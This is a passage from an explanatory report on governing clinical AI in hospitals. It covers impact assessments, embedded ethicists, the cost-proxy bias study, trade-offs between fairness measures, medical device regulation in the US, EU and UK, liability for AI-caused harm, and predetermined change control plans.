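| Model documentation | Training data, intended patients and setting, versions and known limits | The developer |
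| Patient notice or consent form | What the tool does, what data it uses and whom to ask about it | The hospital, ideally after trying the wording on patients |

The two impact assessments overlap, but a tool can pass one and fail the other. The sepsis tool might keep its data secure and still miss more cases among patients who don't speak the local language. Both assessments are more useful when started early. A team that starts the data protection assessment before extracting any records can still drop a data source, but a team that starts it a week before launch can do little more than accept the risks or cancel the launch.

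Bakumenko and colleagues ask developers to document the patients behind a model's training data, including their demographics, their other illnesses and why any patients were excluded. A children's hospital could then see that a tool was trained only on data from adults.

Notice means telling patients that the hospital uses a tool, whereas consent lets them refuse it. Corfmat and colleagues note that many Western jurisdictions require free and informed consent for treatment, and that newer privacy laws in Quebec and California include a right to know about profiling. Separate consent for each sepsis score would be impractical, since many of these patients are very ill and a clinician makes the decision anyway. A clear notice and someone to answer questions seem enough for that use. If the hospital wants to pass records to a company for AI training, it needs to consider consent separately,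 partly because combining datasets can identify people even after the hospital has removed their names.

The amount of explanation should also depend on the clinical risk. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (section on opacity and explainability) links disclosure and documentation to that risk, so a tool that influences cancer treatment would need more of both than a tool that reorders a worklist.

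Published accounts of hospital AI seldom give much detail on ethical and legal compliance. Maimaitiaili, Jiamaliding and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Platform Architecture for Hospital Systems*, reviewed 29 studies and scored five parts of each system from 0 to 5. Security and compliance averaged 1.69, the lowest of the five, compared with 3.17 for clinical and operational use. A score of 0 meant that a study did not address the subject, so some of these hospitals may have had good controls that the studies did not report.

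### An ethicist on the development team

In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) propose that an ethicist work with the developers from planning through to implementation. Ideally the ethicist is a dedicated member of the team, but if the project can't afford that, an ethicist from elsewhere should regularly attend its meetings. They reject the cheaper practice of calling in an ethicist only when developers notice a problem, because developers may miss some problems.

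*Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes how embedded researchers join regular team meetings and, when they can, work in the same place as the developers, where they learn the technical details. On the sepsis project, when engineers suggest using antibiotic orders to define sepsis, an ethicist might ask what happens to patients whom doctors don't take seriously. A nurse might ask the same question, but the ethicist has the time and the duty to pursue it.

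The ethicist may have little power, however. In one arrangement that McLennan and colleagues consider, the lead developer makes the final decision. They recognise that money and hierarchy can override ethical concerns, so they want the team to agree at the start who decides and how to handle disagreements. A company may also hire an ethicist mainly to make its product look responsible, a practice known as "ethics washing". One safeguard would be to send any unresolved disagreement to the hospital's review committee with the test results.

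McLennan and colleagues make a proposal but do not test it in a trial. Their example of success is an ethicist who has worked for years in a Harvard bioengineering institute. This example shows that the arrangement can last, but not that it produces safer medical AI.

### A tool that mistook cost for illness

The best-known design failure in this field involved a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied it at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and referred the others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol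 them.

The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs. The developer had trained the tool to predict the next year's medical costs, which are easy to measure and usually rise with illness. But Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, and their costs were on average $1,801 lower per year for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination within health care. The tool therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. At the score for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

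Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprint the full study for their data science students. It contains three before-and-after comparisons that are easy to mix up:

| Measure | Predicting cost | After the change | The change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients as a share of those automatically selected | 17.7% | 46.5% | A simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until their health was equal at the cut-off |
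| Black patients as a share of the highest-risk group, in the researchers' own models | 14.1% | 26.7% | Training a model to predict active chronic conditions |
| Extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score, in national data | 48,772 | 7,758 | Training on a mixture of predicted health and cost |

The last row shows the often-quoted 84% reduction in bias. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, and none of the models the researchers trained came close to it. All three are results on stored data, so they don't show that any patient got better care.

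Several common safeguards would have missed this flaw. The tool did not use race as an input. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so a fairness test comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown little wrong. Doctors reviewed many of the cases but corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band.

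A hospital could have found the problem later by comparing patients' scores with how sick they were, as the researchers did. But moving the alert threshold or training doctors wouldn't have repaired the tool, because the ranking itself was wrong. The repair required choosing a new target and retraining the model. Before development, choosing a different target might have taken one meeting in which a clinician asked whether low spending always means good health. By 2019, health systems were using this tool on millions of patients.

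The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients and began working with the researchers on a better version, which was still only planned when the study came out. Since then, the Coalition for Health AI has included a care management tool based on insurance claims among the six worked examples in its guide, which covers fairness at every stage, starting with defining the problem. American hospitals report an increase in bias testing, but this is only partly reassuring, because a hospital would still miss this flaw if it tested only whether cost predictions were accurate for each group.

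### Different controls for predictions and generated text

A score and a paragraph can each be wrong in ways the other can't. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two tools from their own hospital, Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan. Both are for dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed.

| Control | Blood pressure warning (predictive) | Support for doctors' rounds (generative) |
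|---|---|---|
| Limits on the task | Predicts whether systolic pressure will fall below 90 mmHg within 60 minutes, in adults on regular dialysis | A list of permitted tasks, and conditions for withholding text |
| Information for checking the output | Pressure trends, fluid removal, earlier sessions and the factors behind the score | The source of each statement, kept separate from the model's own synthesis |
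| Entry into care | An alert linked to a standard procedure, which staff can acknowledge or overrule | A clinician reviews and confirms the text before it enters the record |
| Record | The alert and what staff did | Model and prompt versions, sources and the clinician's edits |

The predictive tool updates every 15 minutes. On test data, its sensitivity and specificity were both 85.8%. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers also report positive predictive value where it matters, but they don't give it for this tool. If pressure fell after one in ten predictions, about 40% of the warnings would be correct.

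The tool warns at 0.355 on the model's own scale, but the hospital rescaled the numbers so that staff see 0.50 at that point. This makes the threshold easy to remember, but a nurse could reasonably take 0.50 to mean a 50% chance of a fall in pressure. A one-line explanation on the screen could prevent this, and a test with a few nurses would show whether it worked.

For the generative tool, the table lists the controls that Liu and colleagues think a hospital should specify. They don't claim that Chi Mei has put all of them in place. The tool has been in use since April 2024 without a prospective clinical study, so it is a better example of what to ask for than of compliance from the start.

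### When fairness measures conflict

Even a careful team can't satisfy every definition of fairness. One common definition, equalised odds, requires the tool to catch the same share of sick patients in each group and to raise false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. Another, calibration, requires a given result to indicate the same probability of disease in each group, so an alert should be equally likely to be correct. Suppose the sepsis tool covers 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, and sepsis is five times as common among the older ones.

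| | Older patients | Younger patients, same error rates | Younger patients, higher alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop sepsis | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 (80% caught) | 16 (80% caught) | 10 (50% caught) |
| False alarms | 90 (10% of the rest) | 98 (10% of the rest) | 11 (1% of the rest) |
| Alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% | 48% |

With equal error rates across age groups, a sepsis alert is much less likely to be correct for a younger patient. Raising the threshold for younger patients makes alerts about equally reliable, but the tool then misses half of their sepsis cases. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain that a tool can have both equal error rates and equally reliable alerts only in special cases, such as when it makes no errors or the condition is equally common in every group.

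The usual answer is to choose the measure that fits the decision. A missed case of sepsis can kill, while a false alarm mostly takes up a nurse's time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary antibiotic, so the team would probably put equal sensitivity first. It would then record the difference in false alarms and ask ward staff whether they can cope. This makes someone responsible for the choice, although the conflict remains. Separate thresholds may also be unacceptable for some groups. Clinicians are used to treating patients differently by age, but doing so by ethnicity could break the law.

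### Checklists and outdated guidelines

A checklist can replace the judgement it is supposed to support, and Pardoux and Kerasidou warn against this box-ticking approach. The cost-prediction tool supports their warning because it could have passed checks for leaving out race, predicting cost accurately for each group and having doctors review cases.

Checklists are good at catching omissions, such as a missing contact for complaints. They work better when teams must give evidence for each item and a reviewer can reject it. *Conversational AI in Hereditary Cancer Care* describes a looser use of principles in designing a chatbot. The principle of human oversight led its researchers to study who does what and when a case should go to a person, rather than only sort their findings under fixed headings. This approach leaves more room for unexpected findings, but it takes more time and two teams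 could reach different answers.

Building clinical guidelines into software creates another problem, because guidelines change. In 2016, an international task force redefined sepsis. A tool that enforced the old definition would have kept applying it to patients until someone updated it. Pardoux and Kerasidou say that automatic updating is technically conceivable but that nobody has developed it yet. Guidelines also fit some patients badly, especially those with several illnesses, because treating one illness can make another worse.

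Pardoux and Kerasidou propose making the whole decision process comply, not just the software. The tool would show an option that departs from a guideline, mark the departure and give the reason for it, and the clinician and patient would decide. This is better than hiding the option, but it gives doctors more to read, and Pardoux and Kerasidou accept that it could cause overload. For the sepsis tool, a modest version would keep guideline rules separate from the model, show each rule's date, and name a clinician who must renew the rule every year or switch it off.

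### Whether it makes care safer

There is very little evidence that compliance by design improves patients' health. Pardoux and Kerasidou make a theoretical case, and Bakumenko and colleagues derive their principles from earlier frameworks and interviews. Liu and colleagues state that their dialysis examples are not evidence of better safety or outcomes. The strongest result, the 84% reduction in bias after the change of target, supports that one repair rather than a programme of assessments and documents.

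The programme also takes nurses away from patients while they work on impact assessments. A hospital with little staff time should probably start with the choice of target and the subgroup tests, where the evidence of preventable harm is clearest. Liu and colleagues suggest studying whether specifications like theirs make reviews more consistent, and tracking overrides, review time and safety events. A group of hospitals could run such a study by giving some review committees the detailed specification and others their usual forms, then comparing how many known faults each committee finds.

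## The rules for clinical AI and who is liable for harm

Before using an AI tool, a hospital must find out whether the law treats the tool as a medical device and, if so, who its manufacturer is. The manufacturer must produce the safety evidence, obtain any authorisation and report serious incidents. A hospital that buys a tool mostly leaves these duties with the seller, but one that builds or alters a tool can take them on without realising it.

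### Whether a tool is a medical device

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease. Regulators judge this intent from the maker's instructions, labels and advertising, so the same code can be a device in one product and not in another.

| Tool | Is it a device? | Who is the manufacturer? |
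|---|---|---|
| An image reader bought from a company | Yes | The company |
| A deterioration score the hospital built | Usually, though the rules are often lighter if only that hospital uses it | The hospital |
| A general language model that a doctor consults | Usually not, if its developer doesn't offer it for medical use | Nobody, until someone gives it a medical purpose |

The image reader is the simplest case, but the hospital still has to check what the authorisation covers. If the reader is authorised for adult chest X-rays and the hospital uses it on children, no evidence supports that use.

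A hospital's legal role can change after it starts using a language model. A doctor who types a question into a general chatbot isn't its manufacturer. But if the hospital connects the same model to its patient records and instructs it to suggest diagnoses, the hospital has given the model a medical purpose and may now be the manufacturer.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes British guidance under which software is not regulated as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. Privacy, discrimination and negligence law still apply to such software.

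### The American test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices in the United States. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
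2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. The main change is to how it reads the third criterion. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool could qualify if it offered a list of options, but not if it made a single recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA now intends not to regulate a single-recommendation tool if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase the FDA doesn't define. If a patient's allergies and kidney function ruled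 out every antibiotic but one, the 2022 guidance gave the developer a reason to show a second, worse choice just to keep the exemption.

The FDA calls this policy enforcement discretion, which is weaker than an exemption because the software is still legally a device and the agency could enforce the rules later. The tool must also meet the other criteria, which is why Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

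Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the revised guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, and that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

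Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the first criterion excludes software that analyses images, so the image reader fails the test. CITI Program, a training provider, gives drug interaction alerts and prioritised treatment lists as examples of software that usually meets the third criterion.

The deterioration score is harder to classify. It uses ordinary record data, but JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that time-critical use can bring software back under FDA oversight. A score like CHARTwatch, which calls a medical team to the bedside within two hours, looks time-critical, and a nurse may be unable to check how the model reached its result. A company selling such a score should therefore expect to need FDA authorisation. It is less clear whether a hospital that builds one for its own patients would need it, because the FDA has concentrated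 on commercial products.

A language model built for doctors might pass if it lists possible diagnoses with sources they can check. But the fourth criterion covers only whether a doctor can review the reasoning, so nobody has to show that busy doctors actually do.

### American rules on transparency and discrimination

Two other federal rules cover tools whether or not they are medical devices. Since January 2025, the first has required companies that sell certified electronic health record systems to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data and how it was tested for accuracy and fairness. This helps more with tools that come with the record system than with tools the hospital buys elsewhere or builds itself.

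In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider cut in certification rules. A hospital that wants the information would be wise to require it in the purchase contract, which federal deregulation wouldn't change.

The second rule, which comes from the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, applies to hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding. Since May 2025, these providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find decision support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity, but left this duty in place.

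The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so a hospital checking only for the listed traits would have missed the cost-prediction tool that underestimated Black patients' needs. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool.

### What the European Union requires of hospitals

European device law puts most diagnostic and treatment software in risk classes that require review by an independent organisation, called a notified body, before sale. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats AI devices that need this review as high-risk. It also has a separate list of high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients.

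Device law places most duties on the manufacturer. The AI Act adds duties for the deployer, which for clinical tools is usually the hospital:

- Use the tool as the instructions direct.
- Give oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it.
- Make sure that any input data under the hospital's control are relevant and representative.
- Monitor the tool, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents.
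- Keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

For tools on the separate list, the hospital must also tell patients that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first use. These duties don't apply to a tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. They would therefore apply to an emergency triage tool but usually not to an image reader, even though a missed tumour can be as serious as a triage error.

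None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to uses on the separate list and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Hospitals have longer to prepare, but patients go without the protections until then.

Manufacturers have complained that the AI Act overlaps with device law, leaving them with two sets of requirements for risk management, documentation and monitoring. The Act lets them combine the paperwork and go through one assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed going further and regulating AI in medical devices mainly under device law. This could also remove much of the Act's requirements for hospitals, since device law doesn't set out hospitals' duties in as much detail.

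A hospital that builds its own tool can skip the usual marking and outside review if it uses the tool only within the same legal entity, runs a suitable quality system, publishes a declaration about the tool, and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital that wants its own deterioration score may find the last condition difficult to meet, because companies already sell such scores.

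A tool that a hospital builds for its own use also appears to escape the AI Act's high-risk category, because no notified body has to review it, unless its use is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. A hospital could therefore face fewer outside checks on a score it built than on one it bought. This makes sense if the hospital's engineers know its patients well, but it also means the hospital approves its own work. If the hospital gives the score to an independent hospital, it loses the exemption.

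### The United Kingdom's National Commission

British medical device rules date from 2002, before today's AI. They let manufacturers register the lowest-risk devices (Class I) without outside review, and a good deal of AI software has reached the market this way. The rules generally don't cover a tool that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients. In England, NHS safety standards partly fill this gap, with one for makers of health software and another for organisations that deploy it.

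In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which would advise on new rules. Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye doctor and professor, chaired the commission, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was deputy chair.

The commission's call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. According to HTN, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient for safety and performance standards. The shares were lower for monitoring after sale (65%) and for data governance and clinical evidence (61% each).

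Patients and industry disagreed about whether the rules were too loose or too restrictive. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that 77% of patients and members of the public thought the rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals more often considered them loose than restrictive (52% against 37%), but healthcare providers more often considered them restrictive (48% against 38%). More than half of each group wanted at least significant reform, though patients and companies probably wanted very different reforms.

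Replies were voluntary, and about two-thirds came from individuals, so these percentages describe the respondents rather than the country. The commission also ran surveys and public discussions. In Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), Denniston puts the total at more than 12,000 patients, clinicians and members of the public.

The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It mainly concluded that regulators should monitor a tool for as long as it is in use, because software changes after approval and performs differently across hospitals. It also wanted the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers, including fines, and thought that some AI products that manufacturers now self-register as Class I may need more oversight.

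### What the commission asks of hospitals

Many of the recommendations concern organisations that use AI. Under what the commission calls a shared-responsibility model, manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators each have their own duties. HTN gives the main ones for providers:

- Contracts should state which risk controls and regulatory commitments the manufacturer and the provider each take on. The aim is to avoid leaving frontline staff "carrying the full weight" of responsibility after launch.
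- Providers should treat readiness for AI as part of ordinary governance and clinical safety. Health departments would develop a toolbox for checking whether an organisation can deploy a specific product, control its risks and govern its use.
- Providers would share their approaches and risk controls, and in return could use a collection of what others have learned.

The toolbox resembles the framework of Legara and colleagues, and its results could affect providers' access to new AI systems. *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) records a proposal to accredit providers with high readiness so that they could offer patients newer AI systems sooner. The final report also links readiness to access, with ready providers as partners in a staged route to authorisation. Well-funded hospitals would probably qualify first, so their patients would get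 both the benefits and the risks of newer tools before others.

The commission also asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring organisations together so that patients can seek redress when care involving AI falls below a reasonable standard. The request doesn't create a compensation scheme.

MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Acceptance doesn't change the law. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the promised steps: draft guidance on managing changes to devices by the end of December 2026, a consultation on classification in 2027, and a full timetable by spring 2027. Until then, a hospital buying a Class I tool should assume that nobody outside the company has reviewed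 it.

### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises its members that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published its view of how existing law would apply to harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) examines the consequences for medicine.

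Suppose an AI image reader that a hospital bought marks a scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and a year later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original scan. A patient in England could consider claims against three parties.

| Target | Basis of the claim | What would probably decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Negligence | Whether a responsible body of radiologists would have relied on the tool in this way |
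| Hospital | Its employees' negligence, and its own duty to see that patients get careful treatment | How it chose the tool, trained staff and supervised its use |
| Developer | Negligence or product liability | Whether the developer was careless, or whether software counts as a product |

The test for whether the radiologist was negligent comes from two older cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. A professional is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would support what they did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. A radiologist who didn't understand the tool, or accepted its result without checking it properly, would find it hard to meet this test.

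Ignoring a good tool could also be negligent. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that finds tumours effectively. Clinicians can face criticism for following a wrong result or for overruling a correct one. The second risk will probably grow as tools improve.

It is harder for the hospital to avoid liability, because it is liable for its employees' negligence and owes patients a duty that it cannot hand to a supplier. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, notes that an NHS trust cannot avoid liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. The trust would compensate the patient and could then try to recover money from the developer, which is much easier if their contract includes a clear indemnity.

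The patient must also prove that the mistake caused harm, which means showing what would probably have happened with proper care. An earlier diagnosis might not have changed the treatment. If the company has updated the software since, nobody may be able to reproduce what the original version would have shown.

The hardest case is when a careful radiologist relies on a tool that is wrong. The radiologist would argue that this was reasonable, and if nobody else was careless either, a negligence claim fails. Product liability is meant for this situation because it doesn't require carelessness, but the British law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover standalone software. Clyde & Co think a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product and a chatbot might not. A patient's right to compensation could then depend on whether the algorithm was built into a machine. The Law Commission, which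 reviews the law in England and Wales, is considering whether to change the definition of a product.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard for a patient to prove one.

### How claims work in practice

In the NHS, the employer normally deals with a claim for harm. NHS Resolution considers a claim against the treating organisation far more likely than one against the developer. Its schemes cover clinical care that involves AI, even when an employee has used a tool the organisation never approved. A hospital doctor who consults a chatbot about an NHS patient is therefore unlikely to pay damages personally. However, the schemes don't pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence, and the doctor could still face disciplinary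 action.

A hospital's best protection is a good set of records. NHS Resolution recommends recording which tools and versions were in use and when, along with contracts, staff training, monitoring thresholds, and clinicians' reasons for following or overruling a result. Clyde & Co suggest that a doctor who uses a chatbot should also write down the prompt and why they agreed with the answer. This is reasonable for an occasional difficult diagnosis. For a score that updates every hour, the software should log the result and staff should record only important decisions.

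In the United States, malpractice is mostly a matter of state law, and the way a device reached the market affects claims against its manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's most demanding review. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had allowed such claims over devices that the FDA cleared because they were similar to existing ones. Most AI devices reach the market this second way, so patients can usually sue the developer, but they still have to prove a defect.

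One of the closest decided cases, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), involved ordinary software. A patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and the family argued that a confusing order screen had delayed monitoring of the patient's oxygen. A federal appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to continue. The decision suggests that a developer can't always blame the clinician who used the screen, but it doesn't settle how a court would judge a prediction that was wrong for one patient but right for most others.

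American hospitals that customise AI tools could also face liability as developers. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes emerging legal frameworks that could treat an organisation as a developer if it "substantially" modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it. If both the hospital and the original developer contributed to the harm, a patient could recover the full amount from either one. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own patients' data may increase its liability even if the model becomes more accurate.

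In an issue brief in late 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the US, assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI tools, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association argues that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when they don't control much of the tool's development and deployment.

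In Britain, Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, makes the same case. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Medical Protection's Sarah Townley welcomes the National Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", but is disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation to update product liability law.

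Both organisations have an interest in moving liability away from doctors, but the principle is sound. A developer can fix a model, and a hospital can decide how many alerts a nurse has to handle, but a doctor on a night shift can do neither. The doctor should still be held responsible for ignoring an obvious error.

### Whether legal uncertainty is the main barrier

Governments and doctors often blame legal uncertainty for slow adoption. It was the obstacle European countries named most often in the WHO survey. In the British call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents in each main group thought liability law was unfit for AI or had gaps.

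The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is less worried. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) explains that the taskforce separates perceived from actual uncertainty and concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI without reform. This is fairly convincing for the image reader, since a patient with a good negligence claim knows to sue the hospital, but less so for standalone software that fails without anyone being careless. Perceived uncertainty can also stop a purchase. Pulse Today quotes NHS guidance that calls liability for AI products "complex and largely uncharted", and a cautious hospital board could easily take that as a reason to wait.

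Adoption figures suggest that the law is not the main barrier, at least in America. Generative AI spread quickly there even though courts had settled none of the main questions about liability. However, much of that growth was in note-writing software, where the legal risk is lower. Predictive AI is far more common in multi-hospital systems than in independent hospitals, although both are subject to the same federal rules. Money and staff explain that gap better than the law does, but small hospitals may also find it harder to afford legal advice.

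Looser rules could shift risk to patients. When a regulator reviews fewer tools, more of the checking falls to hospitals, many of which don't do it consistently. If neither the regulator nor the hospital tests a tool, a fault may go unnoticed until it injures a patient. There is no good evidence yet on whether the FDA's 2026 revision has led to more harm. Strict rules can also harm patients by delaying the approval of useful tools.

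Britain could include software in its product liability law, and hospitals could insist on indemnities from developers, without removing any safety review. Hospitals would then know who pays when a tool fails, and developers would have a stronger reason to prevent the failure. The FDA's revision does much less to reduce uncertainty. It spares some developers a review but leaves hospitals to work out what "clinically appropriate" means and whether the agency will keep its policy.

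## Approval given in advance for changes and repeat adoption

A regulator normally approves one version of a device, but AI tools change often. A developer may retrain a model on data from newer patients, adapt it to new equipment or fix a weakness that a hospital reported. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally has to apply again.

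Manufacturers therefore tend to lock a model once they have permission to sell it, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after approval. A locked model can't adapt when patients or clinical practice change, so it may become less accurate while a better version waits for review. HTN reports that Britain's National Commission concluded that current rules don't easily allow the regular upkeep AI models need.

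Hospitals also repeat each other's work. Each one that wants a tool checks the tool's security, privacy documents and evidence, even if a neighbouring hospital checked the same version a month earlier. According to Patient Safety Learning, people who gave evidence to the commission wanted duplication fixed, among other problems.

Advance approval is meant to reduce both kinds of repetition. A regulator or health service reviews the rules for future decisions once, and decisions that follow them need little or no further review.

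### The predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan, which a regulator authorises in advance, lists future changes to a device and the method for making and testing them. The FDA proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. Plans are optional, but the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

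The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Typical changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from new equipment, and improving performance for a group already within the approved population. The description also covers how often to expect updates, whether software or a person will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

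The modification protocol gives the method for making and testing each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data come from and how the company keeps test data away from the people developing the model. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.
- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a measured drift.
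- Performance evaluation covers the measures, statistical tests and limits for a new version. The company compares it with both the original device and the latest version.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches hospitals, what users learn about it and how the company monitors it afterwards.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device with and without each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause problems together, for instance if one slightly raises sensitivity and the other sends alerts to more people.

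Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If the agency finds problems with the plan that the company can't resolve, it may authorise the device without the plan.

### A scan reader and a new scanner

In an invented example, a company sells software that looks for bleeding in the brain on adults' CT scans. The FDA authorised it for scanners from two makers, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90%. The company expects hospitals to buy scanners from a third maker, whose images look slightly different, so it includes adding those scanners in its plan.

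| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model for other makers' CT scanners that meet a stated minimum image quality; every hospital gets the same version |
| Test data | 1,200 scans from the new scanner, 300 of them with bleeding, from five hospitals that supplied no training data; three specialist radiologists decide which scans show bleeding |
| Limits for the new scanner | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 87% for both sensitivity and specificity |
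| Limits for the old scanners | Neither figure falls more than two percentage points below the original version's |
| If the test fails | The company records the failure and doesn't release the update |
| Notice | Each hospital's named contact gets the results 30 days before installation |
| Rollback | A hospital stops using the new version if it misses 8 or more of the first 40 bleeds on the new scanner |
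| Main risk | Learning the new images could make the model worse on the old ones |

The retrained model finds 276 of the 300 bleeds, or 92%. The confidence interval runs from about 88% to 95%, so the model passes on sensitivity. It also correctly clears 810 of the 900 other scans, and the lower bound of the confidence interval for specificity is about 88%. If performance on old scanners also holds up, the company can release the update without asking the FDA again.

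If the model had found only 267 of the 300 bleeds, or 89%, the lower end of the interval would have been about 85% and the company would have had to hold the update back. The limit applies to the lower end because a model can score well on 300 cases by chance.

Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance blocks a change only after an "unresolvable" failure. The company may repeat a failed test if an investigation shows that a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of damaged image files, spoiled the result. This is reasonable, but it also gives the company an incentive to look for excuses. Developers can also learn what the scans contain by testing on them repeatedly, so the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

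The limit for the old scanners compares each update with the original version. If it compared each update with the previous version instead, five updates could each lose two points, ten in total, without breaking the rule.

The rollback rule goes further than the guidance requires. The FDA only asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version. Here, the earlier version can't read the new scanner's images, so after a rollback the hospital needs enough radiologists to read those scans without the tool.

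### Changes that fall outside the plan

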